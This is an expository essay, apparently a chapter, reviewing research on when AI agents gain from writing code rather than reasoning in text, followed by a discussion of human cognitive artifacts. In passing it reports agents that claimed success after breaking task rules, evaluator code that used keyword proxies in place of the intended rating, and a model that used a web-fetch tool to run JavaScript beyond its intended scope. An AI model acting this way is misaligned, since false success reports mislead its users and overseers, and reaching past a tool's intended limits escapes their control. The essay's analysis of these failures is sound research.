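Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested something close to the letters example in *Recursive Language Models*. Their system stores a long text in a Python environment, where a model can write code to examine it. In one version, but not in another, the code can also call a model on any piece of the text.

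Two of the tests require a judgement about almost every line. In OOLONG, the system receives a long list of questions and must compute totals that depend on the kind of answer each question calls for, such as a place, a number or a person. The list doesn't label the questions by kind, so the system has to infer this from their meaning. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions. Answers are scored by F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are listed.

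| Test | Model | Direct solving | Code without model calls | Code with model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

Without model calls, the programs used keyword rules. Calls raised the score in all four rows, even though GPT-5's code called a smaller and cheaper model, GPT-5-mini. The differences on OOLONG are imprecise because that test had only 50 tasks. Qwen3-Coder's gain of 4.5 points could easily be due to chance, and so could GPT-5's 8-point drop when it used keyword code instead of reading the list directly.

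On OOLONG-Pairs, even code without calls did far better than direct solving. One run with calls produced a list of 10,731 pairs, which a program can assemble easily but would take a model a very long output to write. So a task that needs judgement in one part can still have a mechanical part to which premise 1 applies.

Calls made less difference when the answer lay in a few places. On a test of finding facts among 1,000 documents, GPT-5 scored 88.0 without calls and 91.3 with them. On questions about computer code, Qwen3-Coder did better without calls, scoring 66.0 rather than 56.0. This pattern supports the idea that the calls helped by supplying judgement, not just more computing time.

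The models got the idea of keyword search partly from their instructions, which, in the version without model calls, included a worked example that searched a text for the words "magic" and "number". The system also cut long printouts short, which made it harder for the model to read the text itself. The experiment therefore shows what programs do when judgement is unavailable or inconvenient, but it is weaker evidence of what agents choose when they can call a model.

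In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write programs to evaluate 20 AI agents, using four baseline methods that ranged from a single prompt to a coding assistant that planned before it wrote. The programs could call a model as a judge, and many did, but keyword matching still appeared in 35% to 75% of them, depending on the method.

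Most of those programs combined keyword checks with a model's verdict, and only 10% to 25% relied on keywords alone. A keyword check can be a fair test of some things, such as whether an answer includes a required warning, but some of the proxies were very poor. One program scored travel itineraries by searching for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" got the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. Another was supposed to have an expert rate career advice from 1 to 5, but the code checked for certain keywords instead.

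The agent that wrote the career plan had evidently worked out a better test than the one it coded. Planning alone didn't prevent this, since the method with a planning stage had the highest rate of keyword matching. Zhou and colleagues' own system gives the assistant written guidance and reusable code for evaluation. It reduced the rate to 20%, and none of its programs relied on keywords alone, so most of the substitution was avoidable.

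Agents sometimes use a proxy even when an exact rule is available. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), agents ran a fictional company through Odoo, a business program that handles orders, stock and staff. One task required the agent to buy only from American vendors. The database had a country field for each vendor, but the agent's code searched the vendors' names for words such as "American", "Northern" and "Catalyst".

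Ivanov and colleagues call such shortcuts "lazy code heuristics". They give examples without measuring how often the shortcuts occurred, so the test can't show whether this is a common failure. The agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, so the failure was not due to a lack of basic skill. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had followed the rules.

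Ivanov and colleagues suggest that feedback explains this overconfidence. When an agent misspells a field name, the software returns an error and the agent fixes it. But if, to take an invented example, the agent buys from a Canadian vendor called Northern Supplies by mistake, the software accepts the order. They also suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that training on code teaches models to treat a task as complete once the program runs.

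### Measuring images with code

Many judgement tasks involve perception. Most people can see which mugs in a photograph have steam rising from them, but nobody can easily define a mug or steam in terms of pixels. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a question like this among 544 that people find easy. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

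The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. It also depends on how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions, because they used only ones that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing. But other tests also point to perception as a weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts to perception, 41% to inferring things that the image implies, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions in each of three runs, before an update added the newer GPT-6-Astra.

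A code interpreter can prevent mistakes when a model adds a long column of numbers, but it doesn't directly improve the model's ability to interpret images. Code can still crop and enlarge an image, pick out all the pixels of one colour or measure a shape, and these operations sometimes turn a visual question into a calculation.

Kelly and colleagues gave their models no tools, so their results can't show how much tool use helps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 85 images that people can't take in at a glance. Some tasks involve counting scattered objects, such as patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Others involve following a rope through a tangle or finding shapes that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1% correct, taking about half a minute per image.

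| Model | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |

Code made a large difference for all three models. It helped most with matching and comparing shapes, where an agent can crop the template, measure its outline and test each candidate against it. Accuracy on those tasks was between 43% and 66%. Following a path was much harder. GPT-5.5 solved one of 25 such problems, Opus three and Fable ten. No agent correctly counted the closed loops in a tangle on any of the five images that required it.

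A program can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer if it misreads an image. In one task, an agent had to count the regions enclosed by a network of points and lines. For a connected drawing whose lines meet only at its points, the number of enclosed regions is the number of lines minus the number of points, plus 1. The drawing had 77 lines and 68 points, so the correct answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent used the right formula, but its colour filter found only 67 lines and 56 points against a background that looked like cobblestones, so it answered 12.

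Another agent used a program to find a path through a hedge maze by separating the walls from the corridors. The program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and traced a path through the hedge. The agent accepted the result even though it had an image of the path. Zhang, Tao and colleagues say a glance at the image would have exposed the mistake.

The agents had many chances to look at the images, making an average of 18 to 26 image-related tool calls per problem in addition to running code. Premise 3 allows for a faulty first program if the agent can find and repair the mistake, but here finding the mistake took the same perceptual skill as solving the problem directly. Each problem also took an agent 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

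These figures probably understate what code can do with simpler images. Zhang, Tao and colleagues started with exact geometric drawings and used an image generator to turn them into realistic scenes, with the kind of textures and shadows that cause errors in ordinary image-processing software. A chart with flat colours would be much easier to measure. The images were also synthetic, and there were only five for each kind of task, so the results for individual tasks are rough.

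### When a task asks for reasons

A program can also give a right answer without the reasons that the task requires. In an example from *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The model wrote a script that tried one starting number after another and found three sets: 1 to 6, 2 to 7 and 6 to 11. It concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

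The three sets are right, but a search up to some limit can't rule out a solution beyond it. A short argument can. Write the numbers as *n* + *a*, *n* + *b* and so on, where *a* to *f* are the numbers 0 to 5 in some order, and suppose that

(*n* + *a*)(*n* + *b*) + (*n* + *c*)(*n* + *d*) = (*n* + *e*)(*n* + *f*).

Because *a* to *f* add up to 15, multiplying out and rearranging gives

*n*<sup>2</sup> = (2(*e* + *f*) − 15)*n* + *ef* − *ab* − *cd*.

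The sum *e* + *f* is at most 9 and the product *ef* is at most 20, so *n*<sup>2</sup> ≤ 3*n* + 20, and therefore *n* is at most 6. A program that checks those six starting numbers now completes a proof. The search is the same as before, but the bound guarantees that it covers every case.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call a model's tendency to narrow its reasoning to what a tool can compute, even when the code runs correctly, "tool-induced myopia". To measure it, they assembled PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. GPT-5 selected the problems. Seven models attempted 1,000 of them, once without an interpreter and once with the option of using one.

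Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured accuracy and, for solutions with a correct final answer, three aspects of the reasoning. GPT-5 compared each solution with a reference solution and listed the missing steps. It also compared the model's two solutions to the same problem and chose the one with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic. A smaller model trained to assess mathematical steps rated each solution.

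| Average of seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Share of comparisons won | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Rating from the step-scoring model | 76.7% | 71.1% |

Accuracy improved, but all three measures of reasoning got worse on average. Arithmetic errors became rarer with code, but errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly all the models. The reasoning also tended to get worse as the number of tool calls rose, although harder problems may have caused both the additional calls and the worse reasoning.

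o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 were exceptions to these averages. With code, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.4% and Opus's from 28.0% to 40.5%. The other five models gained only 1.3 points on average, and one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, lost 1.3 points. The judge preferred the solutions with code for both o4-mini and Opus, narrowly for o4-mini and by 58.6% to 41.3% for Opus, so its comparisons showed no loss of reasoning quality for these two models. However, both still omitted more of the reference steps with code and got lower ratings from the step-scoring model.

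The measures depend on models' judgements, and each has a weakness. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that a valid but unusual solution will seem to have missing steps. The step-scoring model seems to handle long solutions badly. It rated GPT-4.1-mini without code at 93.0% and GPT-5 at only 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems.

GPT-5 was also one of the seven models it judged. A bias towards its own work wouldn't affect the comparison between its two solutions, since it wrote both, but a general bias towards textbook proofs could count against any solution that uses computation. Its selection of problems was imperfect too. In a sample of 40, both human annotators agreed with 76.2% of its judgements that Python was helpful but not sufficient.

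Two of the researchers read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This shows that the problem is real, but not how common it is, because they read only solutions that scored poorly on all three measures.

Telling a model to treat code as a source of hints can help a little. When GPT-4.1 was given that instruction, the judge preferred its new solutions to its usual ones with code 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of better and worse solutions raised the preference to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%. The step-scoring model rated both versions slightly below the original, so the measures conflict on whether the reasoning improved.

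A program can sometimes check the reasons for a conclusion. For example, a model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software can then check every step. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Formal checking works because mathematicians have agreed on exact rules for what counts as a valid step, but no comparable rules exist for what counts as a good reason to hire someone or to doubt a witness.

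### Programs that call a model

The main remedy, as in the letters example, is to have the program do the counting and call a model for each judgement. Chain of Code, a 2023 method, builds this into how the program runs. A model may write a line that calls an undefined function, such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`. The interpreter runs every line it can. When it can't run a line, the model predicts the result, and the interpreter continues from there.

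This lets the model include judgements in a program as if they were ordinary operations. But it also makes a line that needs judgement harder to distinguish from a line that contains a mistake. If the model misspells `range`, the interpreter can't run that line either, so the method would have the model guess the result when an error message would be more useful.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's system makes the calls explicit:

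1. The software stores the input as a Python variable and tells the main model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The main model writes code that inspects the input and divides it into pieces.
3. The code calls a model on the pieces, often in a loop, and stores the replies in variables.
4. The software shows the main model a shortened printout. The main model then writes more code or gives the final answer, which can be the contents of a variable.

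A program can make thousands of calls this way without filling the main model's context window. The system is "recursive" because a called model can have its own Python environment and make calls of its own. With GPT-5, allowing two further levels of calls raised the OOLONG-Pairs score from 58.0 to 76.0.

Calling a model from a program doesn't improve the model's judgement. The hypothetical program for counting complaints still misjudges 20 letters, and a vote among several models might not correct those errors, because the models may share them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that when at least five models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason.

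Splitting a task into pieces can also remove information needed to make a judgement. A letter that says only "See my letter of 3 May. Nothing has changed" may be a complaint, but a model cannot tell without seeing the earlier letter. The program could supply that letter, but only if the agent foresaw the need.

Some tasks also require too many model calls. Suppose the company wants to find pairs of letters about the same incident. Judging every pair among a thousand letters would take 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 calls. In OOLONG-Pairs, a model can avoid this by labeling each question once and having code compare the labels. For the letters, the program might compare only those with the same date or address, but it would miss a pair in which one customer got the date wrong.

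Models can also manage their calls badly. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made hundreds or thousands of calls for a simple task on which GPT-5 made about ten, so Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added a warning to its instructions. In one run, it built up an answer through calls, discarded it and kept making calls. Qwen3-Coder also wrote more code with syntax errors. When the researchers allowed it a second level of calls, these errors spread and its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 to 26.0. Training can help. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved by a median of 28% across four tests after training on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the system.

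The agent also has to decide which steps to give to the interpreter and which to a model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made up of many connected parts. With the system, its overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6%, and its score on chess rose from 36.6% to 93.0%. But its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science.

They then added hints that told the main model to break each problem into parts, leave all the reasoning to model calls, and stop if it was writing Python to solve anything. The overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%, which suggests that GPT-5.2 had been writing programs for steps that needed reasoning in words. GPT-5.2 got the highest mathematics score, 37.0%, when it worked entirely in text with a similar set of hints.

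## How much programs help across tasks, and when to write one

GPT-5.2's results show that how much a program helps depends on both the task and the agent's choice of method. On recent benchmarks, the gain from giving a model tools has ranged from nothing to a doubled score.

### Current models with and without tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, compares scores with and without tools on several benchmarks. Their successors came out in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The last two rows of the table are for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. They come from *Section 6* and *Humanity's Last Exam*, two pages of an outside summary of Anthropic's April card.

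| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | Code, image cropping |
| BenchCAD (modelling a machine part from pictures) | Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 | Code, image cropping |
| GDP.pdf (working with professional documents) | Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 85.1% | Code, image cropping |
| ArXivMath (research-level mathematics) | Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | Not specified |
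| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items in screenshots) | Mythos Preview | 79.5% | 92.8% | Python |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Code, web search, fetching web pages |

On the charts, tools removed about three quarters of the errors made by each of the three models Anthropic tested. They also nearly closed the gap between the models, cutting Fable 5.1's lead over Claude Opus 5 from 13 points to about three. A program can locate a curve in an image and convert its position into the units on the axis, which is hard to do by eye. Some of the gain may come from cropping, since the scores don't separate its effect from that of programs.

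In BenchCAD, the model answers with a program that draws a three-dimensional part. The score is the volume the drawn part shares with the correct one, divided by the total volume the two cover. The model writes code with or without tools, so writing code can't explain why it scores higher with them. Tools also let the model run its program, look at the resulting shape and correct the code.

In mathematics, Mythos 5.1 attempted 49 problems four times each and gained only five more right answers out of 196. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model could also search the web, so nobody can tell from these scores how much code contributed. Web and code tools can also overlap. Anthropic found in testing that a model with an unrestricted tool for fetching web pages could run its own JavaScript through public websites. Anthropic then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

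Gains in percentage points tend to shrink as models improve, because there are fewer errors left to remove. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Python raised the older Claude Opus 4.6's score by 25 points and Mythos Preview's by 13. But it removed 60% of Opus's errors and 65% of Mythos Preview's, so it was at least as useful to the stronger model.

### Ordinary models with code against reasoning models

In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a model a code interpreter could replace compute-intensive training in long reasoning. They compared four ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1. The ordinary models could alternate between text and Python for up to ten turns, while the reasoning models worked in text.

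Their method, CodeAdapt, also gives the ordinary model two worked examples that it has produced itself:

1. The model attempts five practice problems six times each, and a checker scores the attempts.
2. Each of the three best solutions to a problem serves as an example while the model tries the other four problems.
3. The two solutions that help most with other problems go into the prompt.

The table shows averages over the four pairs. The creativity score measures how different the chosen words are from one another, and the other scores are accuracies.

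| Task | Text | Code, no examples | CodeAdapt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Collie (writing under constraints) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| MuSR (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity (choosing unrelated words) | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Typos (correcting text) | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
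| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

CodeAdapt won on six tasks, tied on the logic puzzles and lost badly on competition mathematics. Three of the four ordinary models beat their counterparts overall, and all four used 10% to 81% fewer tokens.

Without examples, however, code lowered the average on half the tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine the numbers from 1 to 10 to reach a target, using each exactly once. One Qwen model solved 94.7% of these problems in text, 37.9% with an interpreter, and 87.4% with an interpreter and examples. The model evidently had to learn how to use code on the task.

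Zhang, Colas and colleagues also gave two of the models examples of solutions in text, which makes it possible to separate the effects of code and examples. These are averages over the eight tasks:

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 44.7 | 47.6 |
| Text with examples | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| Code | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| Code with examples | 70.1 | 68.0 |

Code and examples each added three to six points alone, but 20 to 25 together. An agent that gains little from an interpreter may therefore need practice with it more than it needs a better interpreter. On correcting typos, though, Gemini scored higher with examples in text (82.2) than with examples in code (72.4).

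Running programs may not account for all of the gain, because the code versions also gave the model several turns to revise its answer, and Gemini rarely wrote any code for the reading task. The reasoning models had no interpreter, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done with one.

In the constrained writing task, the program often checked whether the model's text met the constraint. It could do this reliably, although it couldn't write the text itself. The model might have to write a paragraph of four sentences, each ending with a given word. In one case, it drafted the paragraph in ordinary language, used code to check the last words, found an error and corrected it.

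### Scripts that cancel the size of a task

Models with code can also keep up their accuracy as a task grows. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, generated 6,840 small programs for models to edit. One kind of edit, for example, was to delete every function that the program never uses. The researchers varied the size of the tasks from 5 to 200 in four ways:

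- the number of functions to edit
- the number of irrelevant functions to search through
- the number of steps needed to work out whether a block of code will run
- the number of additional instructions

Eight models without tools reasoned in text and then wrote out the whole edited program. Six agents could run commands and scripts. An edit counted as correct only if every function gave the right results on 50 random inputs and the edit met the task's other rules.

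The models without tools became less accurate as size grew in each of the four ways, while the agents stayed close to perfect in the first three. GPT-5.4 Mini, working as an agent, even beat the stronger GPT-5.5 without tools on the larger versions of these tasks. The agents often wrote scripts that parsed the code and moved variables, searched it for names, or ran part of it to see the result, and such a script is the same length for five functions as for two hundred.

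This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models without tools, because they had to copy out every unchanged line, which gave them more chances to make mistakes in long programs. The researchers tried having them write only the changes, but that worked less well.

Scripts helped less with additional instructions, such as requests to add comments or tests. Each instruction called for a different edit, so a script couldn't apply one rule to all 200. With 200 instructions, every agent except the one using Claude Opus 4.7 became less accurate.

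Balepur and colleagues then designed a task that is hard to script. The agent receives two classes, which are bundles of related functions, and has to move their shared logic into a common parent class while preserving every difference between them. Accuracy fell as the classes grew. Agents relied too much on function names and had trouble isolating single-line differences. A text search can find two functions with the same name, but it can't determine whether they do the same thing. No program can determine that for every pair of functions, although running both on many inputs will often reveal a difference.

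### Choosing between code and text

An agent with an interpreter has to decide when to use it. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, studied this choice with models from 2024 and earlier. When multiplying two numbers, GPT-4o answered in text if they were short and wrote code if they were very long, and it was right in both cases. With numbers of medium length, it often answered in text and got the product wrong. The weaker GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at shorter lengths than GPT-4o did and got every product right.

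The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, and simple arithmetic shows why that would do the most harm on tasks of medium length. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and writes a correct program with probability *q*. Working in text is better for a task of *t* steps when *p<sup>t</sup>* > *q*, or *t* < ln(*q*)/ln(*p*). With *p* = 0.999 and *q* = 0.9, the agent should switch to code at about 105 steps. If it believes *p* is 0.9999, it won't switch until about 1,054. On a task of 500 steps, it will work in text and succeed 61% of the time instead of 90%. Its overconfidence does no harm below 105 steps, where text is the right choice, or above 1,054, where it writes a program anyway.

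Deciding to write code isn't enough if the code merely restates what the model would have written in text. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues found this in the Game of 24, where the player has to combine given numbers into 24. Take 3, 3, 8 and 8. A model might write a program that evaluates (3 + 3) × 8 − 8, which is 40, followed by a few other guesses. The interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still has to think of the solution. A better program tries every order of the numbers, every choice of operations and every placement of brackets. That makes 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions, which a computer can evaluate in well under a second, and one of them is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24. (The program should use exact fractions. With ordinary decimal numbers, Python calculates this as slightly less than 24, so a search for exactly 24 would miss it.)

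GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o-mini at this game even though both usually wrote code, because GPT-4o-mini more often wrote code that guessed. When models were told to use code, they did so, but they did no better than when they had to answer in text, and sometimes did worse. Across 14 tasks and six models, none of the seven existing methods for steering models between code and text was always best.

All 14 tasks could in principle be solved with code, but some of the programs were hard to write. In a task about planning how robots should lift boxes, one program went into an infinite loop, while a text answer was partly right. Newer models write much better code, so these results are a poor guide to how often current agents choose badly between code and text. It still matters whether a program searches for an answer or only restates guesses, because running a program that restates guesses adds nothing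 but arithmetic.

### A method for deciding case by case

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) found the same fault on a larger scale in *Once Upon an Input*. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to solve algorithmic tasks with programs, more than half of its programs contained an answer the model had already worked out. One question asked how many large objects in a picture were in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. The program set two counts to zero, but the model then used the program's comments to reason about the picture, changed the counts to two and one, and had Python add them to get 3, when the correct answer was 1.

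Their method, Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS), decides separately for each question whether to write a program:

1. **Estimate confidence.** Before trying to solve the problem, the model answers ten questions about it with scores from 0 to 1. They cover matters such as how easily it could formalise the problem and how likely the code is to run.
2. **Choose a method.** A simple statistical model combines the scores into a probability that code is the better choice. If it favours text, the model reasons step by step and answers.
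3. **Extract the inputs.** If it favours code, the model converts the question into structured data. For the picture, this could be a list of objects with their sizes, colours and positions.
4. **Write the program.** The program must take this data as its input and compute the answer from it.
5. **Check the program.** An interpreter and a language model look for syntax errors, unfinished sections, results of the wrong type and answers written directly into the code.
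6. **Revise.** The model corrects the program, the extracted data or both, and the checks run again. If no version passes within the allowed number of rounds, the method uses the last one.

The statistical model in step 2 is a logistic classifier. If the scores are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>10</sub>, it computes *z* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>10</sub>*p*<sub>10</sub> and converts this into the probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The researchers fitted the weights *w* to a fifth of the problems and tested the method on the rest. They also describe a version that needs no fitting.

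The checks in step 5 don't require knowing the right answer, so you can use them on almost any question. For the same reason, a program can pass them all and still be wrong, for example because the model overlooked an object in the picture.

Stein and colleagues tested PIPS on 30 sets of problems, including logic, mathematics, family relationships and pictures. They averaged accuracy with the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest scores. For example, the harmonic mean of 90% and 10% is 18%. Compared with simply asking for a program, PIPS raised this average by 8.6 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.7 with o4-mini and 0.8 with GPT-4.1-mini.

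On the 23 hardest sets, they also measured what each part of the method contributed:

| Version | Harmonic mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Write one program | 4.3% |
| Extract the inputs first | 12.9% |
| Also check and revise | 18.3% |
| Also choose between code and text | 20.8% |

(The paper's text gives smaller gains of 4 points for extraction and 2.2 points for the choice of method.) By these figures, preparing the data and repairing the program mattered more than deciding whether to write one.

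The choice between code and text mattered in 24.8% of cases, where only one of them gave the right answer. Choosing by Gemini's confidence scores gave the right method in 65.3% of these cases, compared with 50% for choosing at random, so the scores were a somewhat useful measure of the model's abilities. Choosing correctly every time would solve about another 9% of all the problems.

Answers written into the code were the most common fault PIPS repaired, with 1,138 cases on the hardest algorithmic tasks. Repairing them raised accuracy on those problems by only 5.2 points, compared with 20.0 points for the 200 programs with syntax errors. The smaller gain makes sense because an answer the model worked out in text is often right, while a program that won't run gives no answer.

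Stein and colleagues also consider it a fault when a program processes a raw image, and they have the model describe the image instead. Describing the image seems right for a picture of scattered objects, but Fable 5.1's results on charts suggest it would be a bad general rule. A description of a curve loses the exact positions a program could measure.

### When a program is worth writing

Programs help most when the agent can state a rule that covers every case. It can do this for deleting unused functions, but not for following 200 unrelated instructions. Without such a rule, the agent is likely to rely on keywords or other proxies, or to write its own guess into the code. Asking for a program slightly lowered accuracy on the tasks that Stein and colleagues tested, which were mostly non-algorithmic.

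The task should also have enough steps or items to justify the risk of a faulty program. A short question can require many steps, as in the Game of 24, and search problems of this kind showed the largest gains in the comparison of simulated and executed code. A program can also be worth writing for a small task if the agent will have to do it again.

For a program to solve a task, the inputs have to be converted into data without losing information the task needs. Results on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, show how much this can affect scores. Claude Mythos 5 got 67.1% on the harder questions when it was given the documents as text and could use code to process them, according to Anthropic. In a separate evaluation by Databricks, which made the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 had to read the same documents as images and got 57.9%. The two evaluations also used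 different software, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but Anthropic says that all models do substantially worse when they have to read the original files.

Finally, a program is safer when its output is easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) is 24, however long it took to find. An unreliable check is less useful, because an agent that rejects too many correct outputs can end up less accurate than one that accepts whatever its program returns. When the check follows a rule but the task itself doesn't, the agent can do the task in text and write a program only for the check, as the models did when they had to end each sentence with a given word.

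## What instruments do for people, and how far the comparison holds

People also choose between working something out in their heads and using an object such as a calculator, a shopping list or a map. Psychologists call these objects cognitive artifacts. According to Giardino's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2025), Donald Norman introduced the term in the 1990s for artificial devices that hold, display or process information that stands for something else, as a map stands for a city. A hammer isn't a cognitive artifact because it doesn't stand for anything.

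### Two views of a calculator

Norman described two ways of looking at a person with such a device. In the system view, an outside observer watches the person and the device complete a task together and sees that they can do more than the person alone. In the personal view, the user sees that the device has replaced the task with a different one.

Someone who would probably get 306 times 238 wrong in their head can use a calculator to get the right answer, 72,828, within seconds. The person only presses eight keys in the right order and reads five digits from a display, while the calculator does the multiplication. The likely mistakes also change, from forgetting a carried digit to mistyping a number. Typing 283 instead of 238, for example, gives 86,598, which looks just as plausible as the right answer.

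A checklist likewise changes a pilot's task from remembering each item to reading the list and acting on it, which can also go wrong. In the late 1980s, the US National Transportation Safety Board named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause of three major airline accidents within 25 months.

Both views apply to an agent that adds up the digits of 2<sup>1000</sup>. From outside, the agent and its interpreter together find the answer. The agent's own task is to write one line of Python, and premise 3 is about how well it does that.

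Hutchins (1999), in an earlier encyclopedia entry, *Cognitive Artifacts*, warns against concluding from the outside view that a tool amplifies an ability. A person who writes a note and reads it later has the same memory as before, but has done a memory task using the different skills of writing and reading. Cognitive artifacts are therefore useful only to people who know how to use them. Some of this knowledge goes beyond what the designer intended. Airline pilots, for example, use an incidental feature of the airspeed indicator to spot deviations of five knots from their target speed.

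Agents also need this knowledge. The Qwen model needed worked examples before it could use an interpreter well at Countdown, which fits Hutchins's account better than the idea of a tool as an amplifier.

### The game of 15

A tool also has to present information in a form that suits its user. In *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of a 1993 book, Norman shows this with a game. Two players take turns choosing a digit from 1 to 9, and each digit can be chosen only once. The winner is the first to hold three digits that add up to 15.

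In Norman's example, player A takes 8, B takes 2, A takes 4, B takes 3 and A takes 5. To choose B's next move, you have to check A's pairs:

- 8 and 4 need a 3, which B has.
- 8 and 5 need a 2, which B has.
- 4 and 5 need a 6, which is free.

B can't win on this turn, because 2 and 3 would need a 10, so B must take the 6. The sums are easy, but keeping track of all the possibilities is hard.

The same position is much easier to read when the digits are in a square:

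| 4 (A) | 9 | 2 (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (B) | 5 (A) | 7 |
| 8 (A) | 1 | 6 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and these eight lines are the only sets of three different digits that do. The game is therefore equivalent to noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A holds two squares of a diagonal, so B has to block the third. The square also makes it easy to see that taking 6 gives B two of the three squares in the right-hand column, so A will have to reply with 7.

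For a computer, Norman says, the arithmetic version is the easier one. A program can test for a win in one line:

`any(sum(t) == 15 for t in combinations(held, 3))`

Here `held` contains a player's digits, and `combinations` produces every group of three. For the spatial version, a programmer can list the eight winning lines, so Norman overstated the difference when he thought a program would need trigonometry to work out whether three marks were in line. But if the program had to read the position from a photograph of a hand-drawn board, it would first have to find the marks, which people do without effort.

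A language model fits neither side of this contrast, because it makes mistakes in long calculations, unlike a computer, and is worse than people at reading images. An agent may therefore need one representation for the interpreter, another for itself and a third for the person who checks its work. PIPS, for example, chooses a representation for the interpreter when it converts a picture into a list of objects and positions before writing a program.

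The best form also depends on what the user wants to do. Roman numerals are good for addition. To add CCCVI and CCXXXVIII (306 and 238), you put the symbols together, sort them into CCCCCXXXVVIIII, and replace five Cs with a D and two Vs with an X. The result is DXXXXIIII, which is 544 in the older style that writes 4 as IIII. You don't need to memorise a table of sums to do this, but multiplying the same two numbers in Roman numerals is very hard.

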